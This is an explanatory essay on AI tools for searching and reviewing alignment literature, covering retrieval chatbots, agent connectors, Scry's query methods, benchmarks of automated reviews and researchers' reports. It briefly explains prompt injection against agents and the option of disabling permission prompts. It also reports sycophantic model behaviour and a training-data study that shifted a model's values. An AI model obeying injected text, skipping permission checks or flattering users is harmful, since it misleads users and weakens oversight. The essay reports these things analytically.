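In 2024 the LessWrong team built a Claude chat window into its site and used the post *Seeking Beta Users for LessWrong-Integrated LLM Chat* to ask for volunteers to test it. The program searched for posts and comments related to the user's question and loaded them into the prompt. The Alignment Research Dataset, by contrast, did not include comments. The program used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a newer OpenAI embedding model.

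The search used both karma and similarity. During the test, the team planned to give similarity more weight and to load more posts by default. The right balance isn't obvious, because relying more on karma keeps out weak posts, but karma also reflects how many people saw a post. One volunteer wanted to use the chat for a literature review and noted that much of the public work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents, is old and was carried over from an earlier version of the forum. This work has a lower profile than recent posts, so a search that favors karma would tend to rank it low. Another volunteer, like one respondent to the 2022 survey, hoped to find posts that discuss similar topics under different names.

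The chat searched only once per conversation. If a user moved from interpretability to debate, Claude had only the posts about interpretability and had to answer questions about debate from memory. A member of the team therefore advised a volunteer to start a new chat for each question.

### When the model does the searching

All of these systems retrieve passages before the model reads anything, so the model can't correct a bad search. An agent can search again after reading the results.

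LessWrong now publishes instructions for AI agents. According to these instructions, an agent can search the site, open a whole post in plain text, read the comments sorted by votes or date, and look up tags, authors and series of posts. A separate project, *EA Forum MCP Server*, connects assistants to the EA Forum through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for assistants to use outside tools and data. The server lets them search by keyword, filter by topic and retrieve complete posts.

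In the debate example, an agent could open the supporter's post and find the paragraph about the judge, read the critic's post until it reached the objection, and then look for a response in the comments. If a search for "debate" produced little, it might try "scalable oversight", a term from one of the posts that means supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check themselves. Even simple keyword search becomes more useful this way, because the agent can try ten terms in a minute.

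An agent can also check citations. LessWrong instructs an agent reviewing a draft to open each source the author cites as part of an argument and check that the author has represented it accurately. AlignmentSearch couldn't do this for its own answers because it used only the blocks returned by its single search.

All of this depends on the agent choosing to take the extra steps. It may stop after one promising post, and a user who reads only the final answer can't tell. It may also read only part of a document, even when it has access to the whole text. Scry's instructions, which ExoPriors' *Ask unprecedentedly nuanced questions* prints in full, advise agents to trim long texts to 500 characters, about half the length of an AlignmentSearch block, so that they don't fill up the model's context window. LessWrong offers a compact version of its posts that leaves out some of the media, mathematics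 and tables, which could remove the most important part of a technical post.

Agents are also exposed to prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in a document it reads. AlignmentSearch couldn't detect such instructions, but it could only write answers. An agent with access to someone's computer can do much more damage. Scry's instructions tell the model to treat everything it retrieves as untrusted. Yet the same page suggests that users could, at their own risk, turn off permission requests in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to avoid approving each search by hand. It advises against doing this with any model weaker than Opus 4.5.

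### Database queries and vector arithmetic

Scry gives the user's assistant more control over the search than any of the other tools. The assistant writes its queries in SQL, and a single query can combine exact words, dates, sources and karma with similarity to an idea. To search by similarity, the assistant describes the idea in a phrase. Scry then computes the phrase's embedding and stores it under a name that the assistant can use in later queries.

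The agent can also do arithmetic with embeddings. One of ExoPriors' examples adds 0.5 times the embedding for interpretability to 0.4 times the one for oversight and subtracts 0.2 times the one for hype. Posts close to the result should be about interpretability and oversight, with little hype.

The operation ExoPriors recommends most is for questions of the form "X but not Y". A search for posts with a humble tone, for example, tends to find posts about humility. To avoid this, Scry removes the part of the search embedding that points toward the unwanted topic. If *a* is the search embedding and *t* is the topic, the new search embedding is

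*a*′ = *a* − ((*a* · *t*) / (*t* · *t*)) *t*,

where *a* · *t* is the sum from the top of the cosine formula. The result is at right angles to *t*, so it has a similarity of 0 to the unwanted topic.

One example from ExoPriors is a request for writing on mesa-optimization since 2023 that doesn't just repeat *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the paper that introduced the term. The model's query finds posts from 2023 or later that contain "mesa-optimization", ranks them by similarity to the topic with the paper's direction removed, and returns the top 25.

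The query can miss relevant posts. It sets a limit of 200 keyword matches, but the search function returns at most 100, according to ExoPriors' documentation. Scry applies the date filter after the keyword search, so it takes the 100 best matches from all years and then discards the older ones. A 2025 post ranked 101st is left out, even if most of the top 100 were written before 2023. Scry has a slower function for exhaustive searches, but the model didn't use it here.

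The subtraction may not work well either. Since the paper introduced the term, the embeddings for the paper and the topic are probably very similar. If their similarity is 0.95, removing the paper's direction leaves an embedding only √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.31 times as long as the original. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the ranking depends entirely on this small remainder, whether or not it is meaningful. ExoPriors warns that concepts with a similarity above 0.9 may be hard to separate. The subtraction could also lower the ranking of a new rebuttal of the paper, along with posts that merely repeat the paper.

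Someone who can read the query can at least see these problems. A Hacker News reader liked Scry for this reason, and thought translating questions into a strict query language was a better use of a language model than treating it as the database. With AlignmentSearch, users could see which passages it had found but not why it had missed others. Many of Scry's users won't read the queries, though. *Announcing Scry* tells them they don't need to know SQL because Claude writes it for them.

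The data can also mislead a model even when its query is correct. ExoPriors warns that the same author may appear as "Eliezer Yudkowsky", "Eliezer" and "@ESYudkowsky", so a search for one name misses what the author published under the others. At one point the page listed more than 65 million documents and about 22 million embeddings, so a search by meaning could cover at most about a third of the documents.

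Models make mistakes when interpreting results, too. In the comments on *Announcing Scry*, the developer used the tool to answer a reader's question about how well the EA Forum represents its community. Another reader objected to a figure in the answer, that 99 percent of posts were about AI when weighted by karma, because none of the forum's top four posts was about AI. The developer agreed, said the data was fine, and blamed a rare error by Opus 4.5. The reader caught the mistake because they knew the forum well, but a newcomer to alignment doesn't know the research well enough to catch a similar one.

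### What still runs, and has anyone tested it?

AlignmentSearch now exists only as part of Stampy. AISafety.info presents Stampy as a working part of its site, but the project is short of money. An undated fundraising page for Stampy's AI Safety Info lists spending of $6,000 a month, half the usual amount, and describes the team as "a skeleton crew". The team wants more funding partly to make the chatbot "actually useful".

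LessWrong's chat doesn't seem to have gone beyond a prototype. When someone later asked about using Claude with the site's posts, a team member offered access to the prototype but thought it still used Claude 3.5 and might need an update. The site's instructions for agents are much more recent. The developer of the EA Forum connector has published its code, so anyone can run it. Scry was running in September 2026, when its developer reported in *Show EA* that users could add it to any assistant that supports MCP. It had 10 billion embeddings by then.

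Nobody seems to have published an error rate for any of these tools on questions about alignment. Researchers have measured unsupported claims in general-purpose assistants, but those systems search different collections with different models. In July 2023, *Chatbot with Your Data* listed more thorough benchmark testing as future work. A member of the LessWrong team compared versions of its chat partly by asking each one why people care about sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret.

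The Stampy team has a form, *Stampy Chatbot Issues*, where users can paste in a bad answer with the question and citations. The reports can help developers fix particular faults, but not estimate how often answers are wrong, because people report only the errors they notice and nobody counts the good answers.

AISafety.info's volunteers could set up a basic test without much difficulty. The site already has human-written answers to many common questions, so they could hide these from the chatbot, have it answer the same questions, and compare the results. In 2023, the commenter who found the poor answer about existential risk proposed a similar check for AlignmentSearch, using a curated set of questions and answers to see whether it got the basics right.

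## How good are literature reviews and reference works written by models?

An assistant such as Stampy answers one question from a handful of passages, whereas a literature review has to cover a whole topic, which may involve hundreds of papers, and organize them to show how they relate. In an automated literature review, language models do most of the searching, reading and writing. Nearly all the tests of such reviews come from computer science, biology and neighboring sciences, with only a few cases from alignment.

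### From a question to a finished review

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SurveyWeave*, describe a recent system that goes through the usual stages:

1. Someone supplies a topic and a short description of what belongs to it.
2. A model turns the topic into search queries, and the program searches both by keyword and by embedding.
3. The program screens the results, which often run to thousands of papers.
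4. A model extracts a short description of each remaining paper and tags the concepts in it.
5. Models group the tags into subtopics, compare several possible outlines and settle on one. The program then assigns papers to the sections.
6. Models write the review, starting with a trial draft that shows where sections overlap.
7. Models check the text against the papers and the outline, and send back whatever needs fixing.

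Having a language model read every candidate paper would cost too much, so SurveyWeave has a model label about 500 papers and trains a simple classifier on the labels, much as Kirchner and colleagues trained one in 2022 to find missing alignment papers. The classifier ranks all the candidates, and a language model works down the ranking 100 papers at a time. It stops after two consecutive batches with fewer than 4 percent relevant papers, so it never reads any relevant papers ranked below that point.

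The system also adds background papers that the core papers cite often. The limit is 16√*n* background papers for *n* core papers, which is 160 for 100 core papers and 320 for 400. Zhang and colleagues reason that a fairly small body of influential work provides enough context.

People and models can disagree a lot about which papers are relevant. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), two researchers and two models, ChatGPT and Claude, rated the same 280 papers. Agreement between the two researchers was only fair, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.310 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Agreement between a researcher and a model was lower, from −0.008 to 0.172, and the models' top choices left out 80 percent of the papers the researchers considered most relevant. The researchers suspect that the models favor papers that are typical of the literature over papers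 that contribute something to it. With only two human raters, some of the gap may reflect their particular tastes.

Models do better at extraction when they have a fixed form to fill in. *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* cites several studies in which models came close to human accuracy on such tasks. They had more trouble when a task required deep knowledge of the subject, and sometimes fell back on what they had learned in training.

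Many earlier systems searched for papers, made an outline and wrote the text only once each, so a mistake at the start stayed in the review. For example, if someone requests a review of ways to supervise very capable AI, the search might find papers on "debate" but none on "scalable oversight". The outline will then have no section for the missing papers, and the model that writes the text cannot detect the omission. Zhang and colleagues observe that agents tend to accept whatever they receive from an earlier stage. SurveyWeave therefore has three agents, responsible for the papers, the outline and the text, and each checks the others' work. The writing agent can request more papers or a new outline. All three agents are language models, so they may still miss the same problems.

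### What the scores measure

A grader can't mark a research report by comparing it with a single right answer, as they could with a factual question. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) explains that success therefore depends on the criteria a benchmark uses. Most benchmarks use some combination of coverage, support and preference.

Coverage is about finding the papers that experts cite. Suppose a published survey cites 100 papers and a system lists 50, of which 20 are in the survey. The system's recall is 20 percent, because it found 20 of the 100. Its precision is 40 percent, because 20 of its 50 papers were on the list. Researchers often combine the two into

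F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is about 27 percent here. F1 is low whenever either number is low, so a system can't get a good score by listing everything.

One survey's reference list is a questionable standard for judging a model's review, because other experts would have chosen different papers. Zhang and colleagues argue that comparing a review with a single human survey rewards similarity to that survey, but that a grader with no human survey has trouble judging coverage. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) describes a benchmark called SurGE that uses 205 human surveys and gives every system the same pool of papers to search. This makes the systems easier to compare, but doesn't determine which papers a review should cite.

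Support measures whether citations back up the text. Citation recall is the share of statements needing citations that are adequately cited, and citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant and necessary. A review can score well on both and still omit the paper that refutes its main point.

The most direct test is preference, in which experts choose the better of two texts without knowing who wrote them. It is also the most expensive, and the result depends on how closely the experts read and what they compare the model's text with.

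### Early wins over human writers

Much of the current method comes from two systems from 2024. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of them, PaperQA2, an agent that can search for papers, follow their citations, collect evidence, write an answer, and return to an earlier step when it has too little evidence. Before the agent writes an answer, a model summarizes each promising passage in relation to the question and scores its relevance. PaperQA2 was significantly less accurate when it had to take its steps in a fixed order.

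PaperQA2 was given 248 multiple-choice questions about details in recent biology papers. It was right on 85.2 percent of the questions it answered, compared with 73.8 percent for people who had, or were studying for, a doctorate in biology or a related science. These people had about a week, full internet access and a payment that depended on their performance. But PaperQA2 declined to answer about a fifth of the questions, and its advantage came from being selective in this way. Over all the questions, it got 66.0 percent right and the people got 67.7 percent, which is not a significant difference.

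The same team used PaperQA2 to write encyclopedia articles about 240 human genes that already had proper Wikipedia articles. Experts graded 375 statements from both sets without knowing which set each came from. They judged 83.0 percent of PaperQA2's statements to be cited and supported, compared with 61.5 percent of Wikipedia's. Another 13.5 percent of PaperQA2's had a citation that didn't support them, compared with 24.9 percent of Wikipedia's. Each PaperQA2 article took about eight minutes and cost $4.48 on average. This is a strong result for a reference work, but the experts judged single statements, not whether an article covered the right things. A specialist's review would also have been a harder standard than Wikipedia.

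*OpenScholar* (Asai, He et al., 2024) describes a system built around 45 million open-access papers. It retrieves passages by embedding, adds results from a paper database and a web search, and reranks them with a second model that reads each passage together with the question. A language model then writes a draft and up to three comments on it, such as a note that the draft covers only one kind of experiment. It searches again if a comment requires it, revises the draft and checks the citations. In computer science, removing reranking from the version with a small open model cut its citation F1 from 47.9 to 28.2. When the team used this process to make training data, a model preferred the first draft to the revised one about 20 percent of the time.

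In the main test of OpenScholar, doctoral students and postdocs answered 108 questions in computer science, physics and biomedicine, spending just under an hour on each. Sixteen experts then compared these answers with those from OpenScholar and GPT-4o. They preferred OpenScholar's answers to the human-written ones 70 percent of the time when it ran on GPT-4o, and 51 percent of the time when it ran on a small model. They preferred the answers from GPT-4o alone 32 percent of the time. Without a search, GPT-4o also made up most of its references. *Nature* accepted the paper, according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026).

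OpenScholar's answers were much longer than the human ones. *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*, in Times Higher Education, reports that its two versions averaged 1,447 and 706 words, compared with 424 for the experts. To test whether length explained the result, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten 50 of the answers to about 330 words. Experts preferred the shortened answers to the human ones or called a tie 75 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the full-length answers, so length probably wasn't the main reason.

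The way the experts judged is a bigger limitation, because they spent about five minutes on each comparison, which is too short to open many of the cited papers. In a sample of 59 written explanations, experts named coverage as a key factor in 29 percent and mentioned citations in only 9 percent. Some experts also complained that the cited papers were out of date or less representative than others in the field, which a newcomer to alignment would have trouble noticing.

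### Newer agents on whole topics

Models do much worse when the task is to review a whole topic. For *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 105 people who had written AI papers and matched them to topics they knew. The topics came from well-cited AI surveys, so this is the closest of the large tests to alignment, though it did not use alignment texts. The experts compared anonymous pairs of drafts on five criteria and made about 3,000 judgments. AI systems won 23 percent of their matches against human drafts (208 of 904, counting only matches with a clear winner).

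The team also turned wins and losses into ratings, as in chess. The human drafts came first on every criterion, by very different margins:

| Criterion | Best AI system | Points behind the human drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Support for claims | GPT-5.2 | 29 |
| Coverage of the literature | GPT-5.2 | 155 |
| Structure | GPT-5.2 | 180 |
| Research suggestions | Sonar Deep Research | 199 |
| Overall usefulness | GPT-5.2 | 220 |

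GPT-5.2 was nearly as good as the human drafts at citing suitable sources for its claims, but far worse at organizing earlier work into categories that clarify how approaches relate, which is much of what a newcomer wants from a review. Extra computation didn't reliably help. Sonar Deep Research, an agent from the search company Perplexity, used more than eight times as many tokens per review as GPT-5.2 and got a lower overall rating.

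The 70 percent for OpenScholar and the 23 percent here are compatible. OpenScholar's experts compared answers to specific questions, and the human writers had about an hour, which is little time to read and gives an advantage to a program that can search 45 million papers. The drafts here cover whole topics, so they depend more on organization. Zhao and colleagues also treat their human drafts as an upper bound, so those drafts were probably better than the human answers in the OpenScholar comparison. However, the 23 percent may understate how well current models do, because it pools strong and weak systems, and newer models have since replaced the best of them.

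Coverage remains a problem for agents that search on their own. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven research agents found 20.92 percent of the papers that experts had cited in their surveys. In a re-test, three more recent agents found at most 25.14 percent, and they improved mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision. An agent that misses three quarters of a survey's references has probably missed some important ones, though it may have chosen reasonable alternatives to others.

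In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measure coverage of ideas instead of papers. They built trees of related knowledge from Wikipedia and used them to write 144 research tasks and 44,102 items that a good report should contain, about 300 per task. Overall coverage is the square root of breadth times depth, so a report with 90 percent breadth and 36 percent depth scores about 57 percent. The best of 16 agents scored 57.04 percent. Because the items come from Wikipedia, the method probably works poorly for conceptual alignment research, much of which exists only in forum posts.

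Across 36 topics, SurveyWeave scored 6 points higher than the best earlier survey-writing system and 8 points higher than Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Its developers also designed the scoring, which is based on evidence, coverage, synthesis, new insight and presentation. These results are reasonable evidence that going back to fix earlier stages helps, but they don't show that experts would prefer its surveys to ones written by people.

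### What automatic graders miss

Expert judgments are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model do the grading. Zhao and colleagues tested this by comparing the model's ranking of the systems with the experts'. The correlation was about 0.47, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The graders were worst at judging structure and research suggestions, where the AI systems were also furthest behind the human drafts, so a developer who relied on them could easily think a system had caught up when it hadn't. After the team gave the grader examples of expert judgments, the correlation rose to about 0.79.

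Models have become better graders, at least in some settings. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several models scored 72 research ideas. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, about as well as the experts' scores correlated with each other (0.57). In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 compared pairs of machine-written research reports, agreeing with individual experts 68 percent of the time and with the majority on 8 of 10 pairs. But in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), no model's ratings of research ideas correlated with the experts' above 0.35 on any dimension. Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also rated machine-written hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own, but the experts did not. Those two models are much older than GPT-6 Astra, which may explain part of the difference.

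None of these three studies is about literature reviews, but one result from *InsightPro* is relevant because readers of conceptual alignment work mostly want to know whether an argument is sound. Soundness was the only dimension on which GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other. It was also the dimension the experts found hardest to agree on.

Grading against a fixed list of criteria has its own weaknesses. For their computer science questions, Asai and colleagues had experts list the key ingredients of a good answer, about four per question. These ingredients counted for 60 percent of the score, and general qualities such as length and citations made up the rest. The team found that the experts often asked for background that the question didn't strictly need, and that language models are good at supplying background. Developers could raise their scores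 by adding more of it without improving the answers. A grader using such a list also can't penalize a review for ignoring an objection unless the list's writer knew about the objection.

### A survey for other agents to read

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, four librarian agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a literature survey for the researcher agents. It is one of the few automated reviews on alignment itself. The librarians divide the subject into general methods for training safer models, methods for the particular failure, the causes and measurement of that failure, and recent related work.

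Each entry in the survey covers the idea behind a method, when the method would or wouldn't help, its mathematical objective, and the steps and settings needed to reproduce it. Librarians read the existing entries before adding new ones to avoid duplicates. The researcher agents can add entries later. One of them, while working on sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated beliefs even when they are false), added an entry about training a model on its own outputs so that it forgets less.

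The researchers measured the survey's effect only for sycophancy, with one run per condition. They scored each run by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. Without internet access, agents with a survey prepared in advance closed 29.4 percent of the gap, and agents without one closed 20.7 percent. The full setup, with both the survey and the internet, closed 23.3 percent. Internet access shouldn't make a survey less useful, so the lower figure is probably noise. When the researchers repeated a condition, the results varied by more than the differences between conditions, and they call the ordering suggestive.

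Even a clear effect would not have shown that the survey was accurate, because these agents can test a recipe by training a model with it, and a bad recipe gets a bad score. A reader of a machine-written review of arguments about deceptive alignment can't check its claims this way.

The agents also stayed close to the best-known work. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a well-known 2023 approach. On power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The survey may have contributed, but the agents could also search the web and see each other's scores, and the experiment doesn't separate these influences.

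### A wiki with Claude's guesses in it

The Longterm Wiki is a reference work on AI safety and related organizations. Ozzie Gooen, who develops forecasting and estimation tools, has language models write all of it, mostly through Claude Code. A basic page costs about $3 to $6, roughly what a PaperQA2 gene article cost in 2024, and a better one costs perhaps $10 to $30.

Gooen describes the wiki as early and experimental, and says pages may move and terminology may be inconsistent. It is also somewhat opinionated, since it is meant to represent roughly the median view among people in effective altruism who focus on the long-term future. Claude estimates many of the percentages and letter grades, and Gooen warns that any number without a citation may be Claude's guess.

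Such a guess may be correct, but a reader can't easily check it.

Gooen suggests that people could have another language model summarize the parts of the wiki that interest them. This is convenient, but it makes readers more likely to miss the warning. The second model could present a probability that Claude guessed for a wiki page as an ordinary figure with a link to a reference site.

### Reviewing arguments

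A statement about a gene is fairly easy to check against the paper it cites. Much conceptual alignment research consists of arguments and positions, so a review of it has to explain what someone claims, why, and what the best reply is. The closest comparison is philosophy. *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?*, by Himmelreich and Meyer, presents PhilLit, an open-source tool that runs on Claude. It writes an overview of 3,000 to 4,000 words, organized around debates and positions, with an annotated bibliography. A review costs about $9 to $13 under usage-based pricing.

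PhilLit searches only academic sources, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and the index PhilPapers. It checks every author, title, year and page number against bibliographic databases and removes any detail it can't confirm. According to Himmelreich and Meyer, the bibliography may therefore have gaps but won't contain made-up details. These checks can confirm that a paper exists but not that the overview describes its argument fairly, which is the harder part in both philosophy and alignment.

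Restricting the sources would also work less well for alignment. Himmelreich and Meyer complain that ChatGPT cites obscure Reddit posts, and a philosopher loses little by excluding them. An alignment tool would have to include forum posts, because much of the theoretical work is there, so it would need another way to filter out bad ones.

Himmelreich and Meyer say they don't know how good PhilLit's reviews are. They want a review to be accurate, comprehensive, perceptive and helpful, and have planned two studies in which philosophers judge reviews on topics they already know well. Alignment researchers could run a similar study on topics such as debate or mesa-optimization, but nobody seems to have published one.

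Some philosophers who commented on the post objected to using models to read papers at all. One argued that reading is part of the joy of the work, and that handing it to a machine makes no more sense than a musician having software listen to music. David Wallace replied that it depends on the purpose of the research, since nobody would object to a cancer researcher using such a tool if it led to cures. Most alignment researchers would probably agree with Wallace, because they care more about making AI systems safe than about enjoying the literature. It is still an open question whether the tool finds papers its user would have missed. Himmelreich said that when he searched by hand, he often discovered months later that he had overlooked an important paper. Another commenter doubted that Himmelreich would miss fewer once he stopped searching for himself.

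## What do alignment researchers find the tools useful for, and where do they fail them?

Alignment researchers have mostly judged these tools by trying them in their own work. The most detailed reports come from theoretical researchers and give their impressions of the models available at the time. Models have improved greatly since the earliest reports.

### Wentworth's doubts about building tools

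In early 2023 John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, argued that most people who wanted to build AI tools for alignment were unlikely to build good ones. Most of them had almost no experience with the hard problems of alignment, so he expected them to speed up steps that weren't holding anyone back. He did count Google Search as a useful tool, and thought a good tool might double a researcher's productivity or, optimistically, multiply it by five to ten.

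His examples came from his own work. He had no use for a language model that suggests random ideas, because he wasn't short of ideas. A better programming tool would help only a little, because coding an experiment took him hours or days, while working out which experiment was worth running took weeks or months. Most of his theoretical work was finding the right definitions. With a theorem prover, he could find out that a definition didn't let him prove what he wanted, but not how close he was.

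A formula from computing, Amdahl's law, shows how much this matters. If a step takes up a share *p* of someone's time and a tool makes that step *s* times faster, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose Wentworth takes 30 working days to choose an experiment and 3 to code it. Even a tool that codes instantly would make him only 1.1 times as fast. One respondent to the 2022 survey spent about 20 percent of their time reading, so a tool that made reading five times faster would make them about 1.19 times as fast overall. The respondent who spent at least 70 percent of their time coding and debugging would be about 2.3 times as fast if a tool made that work five times faster.

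The formula assumes that the other steps stay the same, but a good search can make some of them unnecessary. One commenter recalled that the people behind infra-Bayesianism had worked out from scratch a lot of mathematics that already existed in the theory of imprecise probability, which uses ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers. Another replied that infra-Bayesianism is significantly more general, but agreed that a tool for finding such mathematics would be very useful. Finding the existing work at the start might have saved months, far more time than it takes to read a few papers.

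Wentworth compared the tool builders to a startup that makes products for biology labs although none of its founders has worked in one. He guessed that this lack of experience would cut the startup's chance of making something really useful by a factor of ten, even if the founders carefully studied their users. He advised the tool builders to do alignment research first, then build a prototype for one person or a few.

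One of the people who worked on the 2022 survey and corpus mostly agreed. This person had already taken six months away from building tools to do alignment research, and planned to keep doing both so that each would inform the other. They were aiming for at least a tenfold speedup, and were still unsure when to give up if the tools fell short.

Another commenter thought a lack of experience would lower the chance of success by 30 to 80 percent, not 90 or more. Google Scholar, for example, helps people in many fields that its makers presumably don't know well. But the commenter couldn't name any product that had tripled anyone's research speed, and suggested that people who think they have one ask themselves whether they would rather work nine hours without it or three hours with it.

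A contributor to *A minimal viable product for alignment* was more hopeful about weak AI. They called building weak systems that help with alignment "extremely important" and a significant part of their optimism. They thought getting good alignment research out of early AI systems was about as important as doing the research themselves. They also said the best way to automate a kind of work may be to do a lot of it first, which is close to Wentworth's advice.

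### Demski's experience in 2024

Abram Demski, one of the most prolific theorists in the 2022 corpus, described his attempts to use language models in *LLMs for alignment research* (2024). He had mostly used versions of Claude older than Claude 3 and found GPT-4 worse than Claude 2 for his purposes.

Demski found language models useful for programming because he could keep pointing out errors until the code worked. When he discussed technical safety research with them, he wrote, "I just get garbage." The two tasks seemed similar to him. In programming, the model turns a person's ordinary description into code, and in his own field, which he calls mathematical philosophy, the aim is to turn such a description into axioms and definitions.

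By default, the models enthusiastically agreed with Demski and summarized his points back to him, without adding new ideas or useful criticism. Claude's attempts at more structured reasoning were usually wrong. Demski wasn't sure why. He thought the models might have been trained on much less mathematical philosophy than code, and that the subject might be harder, but neither explanation fully satisfied him. He also noted that language models help beginners more than experts, so they may have helped him more with code simply because he was a worse programmer than safety researcher.

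The way Demski used the models may have contributed. When a commenter asked for his prompt, he said he typically typed many pages of thoughts about a topic, skimmed or ignored Claude's replies because they were bad, and continued. The commenter had never had any success with long conversations, but got good results by asking one question, then rephrasing it and regenerating the answer several times. Demski had not run systematic experiments, so nobody knows how much better he would have done with this method.

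He still thought that making models useful for safety research should be a priority. If models speed up programming but not alignment theory, they advance AI capabilities faster than AI safety. He proposed pairing safety researchers with engineers who would build tools for them. He wanted the researchers to have their own approach to alignment, because a plan only to speed up alignment research with AI doesn't specify what that research is.

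One of the tools he had in mind would let an expert correct a model in detail:

1. The expert highlights a faulty part of an answer.
2. The tool suggests corrections, and the expert picks one or writes another.
3. The tool proposes a change to the model's written principles that would prevent the same fault.
4. It shows how the change would affect other answers, including in ways the expert didn't intend.
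5. The expert revises the change until the results look right.

The corrections would carry over to later conversations, so Demski expected the model to become something like a wiki for the field. He compared the model to a more sophisticated version of Stampy, the AISafety.info chatbot. In the comments, someone working on Stampy said they expected that at first it would mainly help people find existing knowledge, but offered to make a version for brainstorming.

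### Reports from 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 Demski asked whether anyone knew of a case where a language model had helped a scientific or mathematical project with an insight that wasn't already in its training data. He thought it plausible that such cases existed, but Cole Wyeth, another theorist, predicted that nobody would find one. AI systems have since produced important new results in mathematics, so Wyeth's prediction hasn't held there.

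In March 2026 someone on LessWrong asked *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*. The main answer, apparently from Wentworth, said that his colleague David Lorell tried to hand something to a language model at least once a day on average. By his account, the models worked best as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding known facts relevant to a problem. Sometimes they combined a few such facts into a technically dense but conceptually simple proof, and very often they wrote useful code by combining known pieces. They were almost always useless for anything novel, because they strung together words that sounded relevant but made no sense.

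After Anthropic released Claude Fable later that year, a commenter asked whether Fable or another new model, Sol, was any different. The commenter hadn't noticed a significant difference, but admitted to having become lazy about testing. One person replied that Claude Code had dramatically sped up their team's programming even before Fable and could write simple experiments well, but that it still had mediocre taste and, apart from coding, was "still mostly Google Search Plus Plus". Another replied that both new models were definitely better at what earlier models already did fairly well, and that testing was still under way.

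Others have been more impressed. Zvi's newsletter *AI #176 Part 1* (mid-2026) reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, considered a new model, apparently Claude Fable 5, a large step up in decision theory. Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, and is a large part of agent foundations. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (October 2026), a post about people whose present and future selves work against each other, discloses that AI substantially helped develop the mathematics.

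These reports may all be accurate. Someone who already has a clear question can get a lot of help with the mathematics, and anyone who knows the subject can check a proof. Wentworth's difficulty in 2023 was with an earlier step, choosing definitions that capture the real problem, and success at proving theorems is weak evidence of ability at that step. But the March report is now nine months old and comes from one small team, and the later replies were undecided about the newest models, so language models may no longer be useless for novel theory.

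All the reports that discuss search find it useful, even the most negative ones. One critic who opposes using language models for brainstorming or core writing in any research is open to using them to search and to summarize large amounts of information. Search is also the task closest to what a literature tool does. But newcomers, unlike Wentworth's team, often can't tell a relevant fact from one that only sounds relevant.

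### Why models help more with empirical work

Reports about empirical research, such as the earlier comment about Claude Opus 5.5, are more positive. For literature tools, this is partly because empirical papers normally state what the researchers did and what they found. For example, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* describes a model trained on documents about a fictional charter for assigning crews to trading ships. When the charter conflicted with profit, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. After the researchers changed 2 percent of its later training examples to favor profit, it followed the charter 13 percent of the time. A reader can check in a minute whether an assistant has reported these numbers correctly.

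Writers of conceptual research leave much more unsaid. They may assume that readers know which objections earlier posts have answered. Wentworth, who had spent about two years training researchers, noticed that many of the most important skills involve keeping track of things mentally, such as a concrete example behind some mathematics or which constraints on a solution matter most. Since experts rarely write these things down, even a faithful summary leaves them out. If he were to build research tools, Wentworth would start with ones that make this information visible.

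Conceptual work is also harder to check. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, separates research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods from conceptual research, where neither helps much. He is more optimistic about automating the first kind, and hopes that a lot of it would help people automate the rest safely. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that alignment involves many "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise. They argue that people's approval of an answer on such tasks doesn't show that it is correct, so training models on that approval isn't enough.

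Experiments on automated research have therefore started with tasks that are easier to score. Anthropic had its agents work on failures such as deception and sycophancy partly because public benchmarks for them already existed. Good results on these tasks are encouraging for empirical research, but they don't show that an agent can tell a sound argument about future AI from a weak one.

In a discussion of Carlsmith's essay, one researcher pointed out that if a model says a paper is missing a key concept, a person can usually verify this, but if it says the paper looks fine, the person can't verify that nothing is missing. The researcher had run into this problem when a model agreed with an explanation without mentioning a serious confusion in it. Carlsmith replied that other sciences face much the same difficulty, and that companies have strong reasons to solve it.

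The same is true of literature searches. When a model finds an old paper that already contains a theorist's idea, the theorist can open the paper and check. If it finds nothing, the idea may be new, or the earlier work may use different words or be a forum post that isn't in the collection. Theorists can therefore rely on the models as search engines, but not to establish that an idea is original.

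### Questions that contain their own answer

The way someone asks a question can also make an assistant's answer one-sided. Ben Stolovitz, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), uses language models as "secondary librarians" and says they reliably find sources he missed. But he distrusts them, because a person can find evidence for almost any position in good faith, and in his experience ChatGPT "readily agrees with any premise you hand it" and supplies citations. He thinks ChatGPT lacks the consistent view of the world that a human librarian or scholar has, which a reader can get to know and allow for.

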